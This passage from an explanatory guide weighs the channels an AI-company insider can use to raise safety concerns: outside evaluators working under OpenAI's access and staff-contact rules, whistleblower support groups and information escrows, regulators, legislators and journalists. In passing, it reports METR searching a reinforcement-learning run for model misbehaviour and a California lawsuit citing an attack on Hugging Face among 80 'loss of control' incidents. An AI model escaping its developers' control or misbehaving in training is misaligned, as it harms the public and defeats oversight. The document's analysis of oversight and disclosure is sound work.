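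- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward. It had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

These evaluators will see some material that outsiders seldom see. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data and saved versions of unfinished models where an evaluation needs them. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

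The rules about talking to staff make the arrangement a poor route for whistleblowers. Apollo may have substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can't publish anything based on information from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

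If an engineer whom OpenAI has not approved told Apollo that a test had been skipped, Apollo would have to involve the company, which would probably learn who had come forward. If Apollo already had access to the test records, it could look for the missing results and publish what it found. If the records were outside the agreed scope, it might be able to publish only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a claim.

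Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that there is a process for getting statements about things they learn informally, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

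OpenAI has a fair reason to confirm what employees say before anyone publishes it, since a junior engineer may misunderstand a system or accidentally reveal a secret. Its reason for wanting to know who started the conversation is much weaker. The rule about unapproved staff also removes much of the protection that on-site evaluators could give a whistleblower.

Evaluators are also used to keeping the company's secrets rather than an insider's. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes practice interviews in which new staff learn to handle sensitive questions, six levels of confidentiality, and a rule that only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model may see its answers. These habits might keep an insider's name from spreading, but METR designed them for another purpose. METR takes donations, and it accepts free access and computing credits from AI companies.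 An evaluator that depends on access has some reason to avoid upsetting the company that grants it. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists evaluators among the people to whom an insider can make a protected report.

### Support organisations

A support organisation can help an insider avoid a serious mistake before they talk to anyone else, though it can't inspect a company or stop a release. AIWI's Contact Hub puts insiders in touch with specialised lawyers, many of whom work free of charge. It also offers grants towards legal defence costs and advice on digital privacy. Conversations with a lawyer to get legal advice are usually privileged, but what an insider tells a charity's other staff may not be, so it is best to ask for the lawyer first.

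AIWI also runs Third Opinion, a service for people who aren't sure whether something is dangerous. The insider asks a question without revealing confidential information, and AIWI and the insider choose independent experts to answer it on a secure platform. Our engineer might ask what level of help with growing a virus should delay a model's release, without naming the company or describing the model. The answer could save her from raising a false alarm or give her the confidence to go to the attorney general. But the experts can only judge what she tells them, and she may leave out a confidential detail that would have changed their answer.

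Some groups try to help insiders who are afraid to speak up alone. Psst.org, a nonprofit co-founded by Amber Scorah, has an encrypted "digital safe" where they can leave information and be matched with others who have similar concerns. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic called this kind of arrangement an "information escrow" in 2012.

An example with invented numbers shows why an escrow might work. Suppose five engineers know about a skipped test, and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it alone. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23 per cent. Now suppose each has a 40 per cent chance of leaving a report in an escrow that will release it only if a colleague leaves one too. The chance that at least two do so is about 66 per cent, and the recipient then gets at least two reports instead of possibly just one. The escrow works less well if the insiders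 don't know it exists, or if only one person saw the problem. It also has to be extremely secure, because a hostile employer would want its list of would-be whistleblowers.

Most of these groups depend on donors, as Frances Haugen's lawyers did, and critics can attack that funding. A donor's support for a lawyer is very weak evidence about whether the client is telling the truth, since people with true and false stories both need lawyers. The funding would matter more if a donor had chosen the target or stood to profit from the damage. An insider can reduce the problem by asking beforehand who funds the group and whether any of the donors invest in a rival company.

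### Regulators

A regulator can often demand records, so it is the best place to report for someone who knows where the evidence is but can't safely take it. In California, safety staff can report to the attorney general, and insiders anywhere can write to the EU's AI Office through its encrypted channel.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, describing the attack on Hugging Face as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. It is not publicly known whether insiders' reports contributed to the case. The lawsuit could help future whistleblowers because the state can use it to seek internal documents that an employee would get in trouble for copying.

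SB 53 protects our engineer if she reports the danger to the attorney general, but it doesn't require a company to get the state's permission before it releases a model. If the company has broken no rule, the attorney general may believe her and still have no obvious way to stop the release. Ganz and Koch argue that having an agency with the power to act is as important as protecting the person who reports.

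Agencies can also fail because they don't understand a report or take too long to answer it. Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI disclosures to have technical experts available. They also recommend deadlines like those in the EU's Whistleblower Directive, which requires an acknowledgement within seven days and a substantive response within three months. Three months is reasonable for a report of accounting fraud, but it is much too slow when the report concerns a model due for release within days.

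### Legislators

Legislators can ask companies embarrassing questions, hold hearings and change the law. After OpenAI insiders complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024, five senators wrote to Sam Altman asking OpenAI to confirm that it had removed any terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns, and to explain how it checked its progress on safety commitments. In a letter the following month, Senator Grassley asked how many employees had sought the company's permission to disclose information to federal authorities. A large number would have suggested that the contracts were obstructing disclosure, although a small one might have meant that people were too frightened to ask.

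A company can ignore a letter from members of Congress. According to Koch, Turner and Scorah, OpenAI refused to tell members about other incidents. A committee can issue a subpoena, but usually only with the support of its chair or majority. The House Democrats who wrote to Altman about the dismissed researchers were in the minority. They will be in the majority from January 2027, so their next letter may be harder to ignore.

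Congressional offices often protect sources well, but an insider should agree with staff on how the information may be used before sending anything. Staff may want to share it with another office or quote it at a hearing, and a detail that seems harmless to them may identify the source.

### Journalists

A journalist can reach everyone else on this list at once. OpenAI changed its exit paperwork within days of the first Vox story, and Meta removed rules that allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" chats with children after Reuters asked about them. Press coverage is less likely to persuade a company to abandon a new model.

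Journalists can't force anyone to hand over records, and an insider who talks to one usually has little legal protection from being fired. California law protects reporters from being held in contempt for refusing to name a source, but an employer can still search its own systems, so the insider's work account is often a bigger risk than the reporter.

Many people also misunderstand the terms reporters use. "Off the record" generally applies only if the reporter agrees to it before the insider speaks, and reporters don't all mean the same thing by "on background". Our engineer should ask whether the newspaper will publish her job title, how many people will know her name, and whether the reporter plans to quote her to the company when asking for comment.
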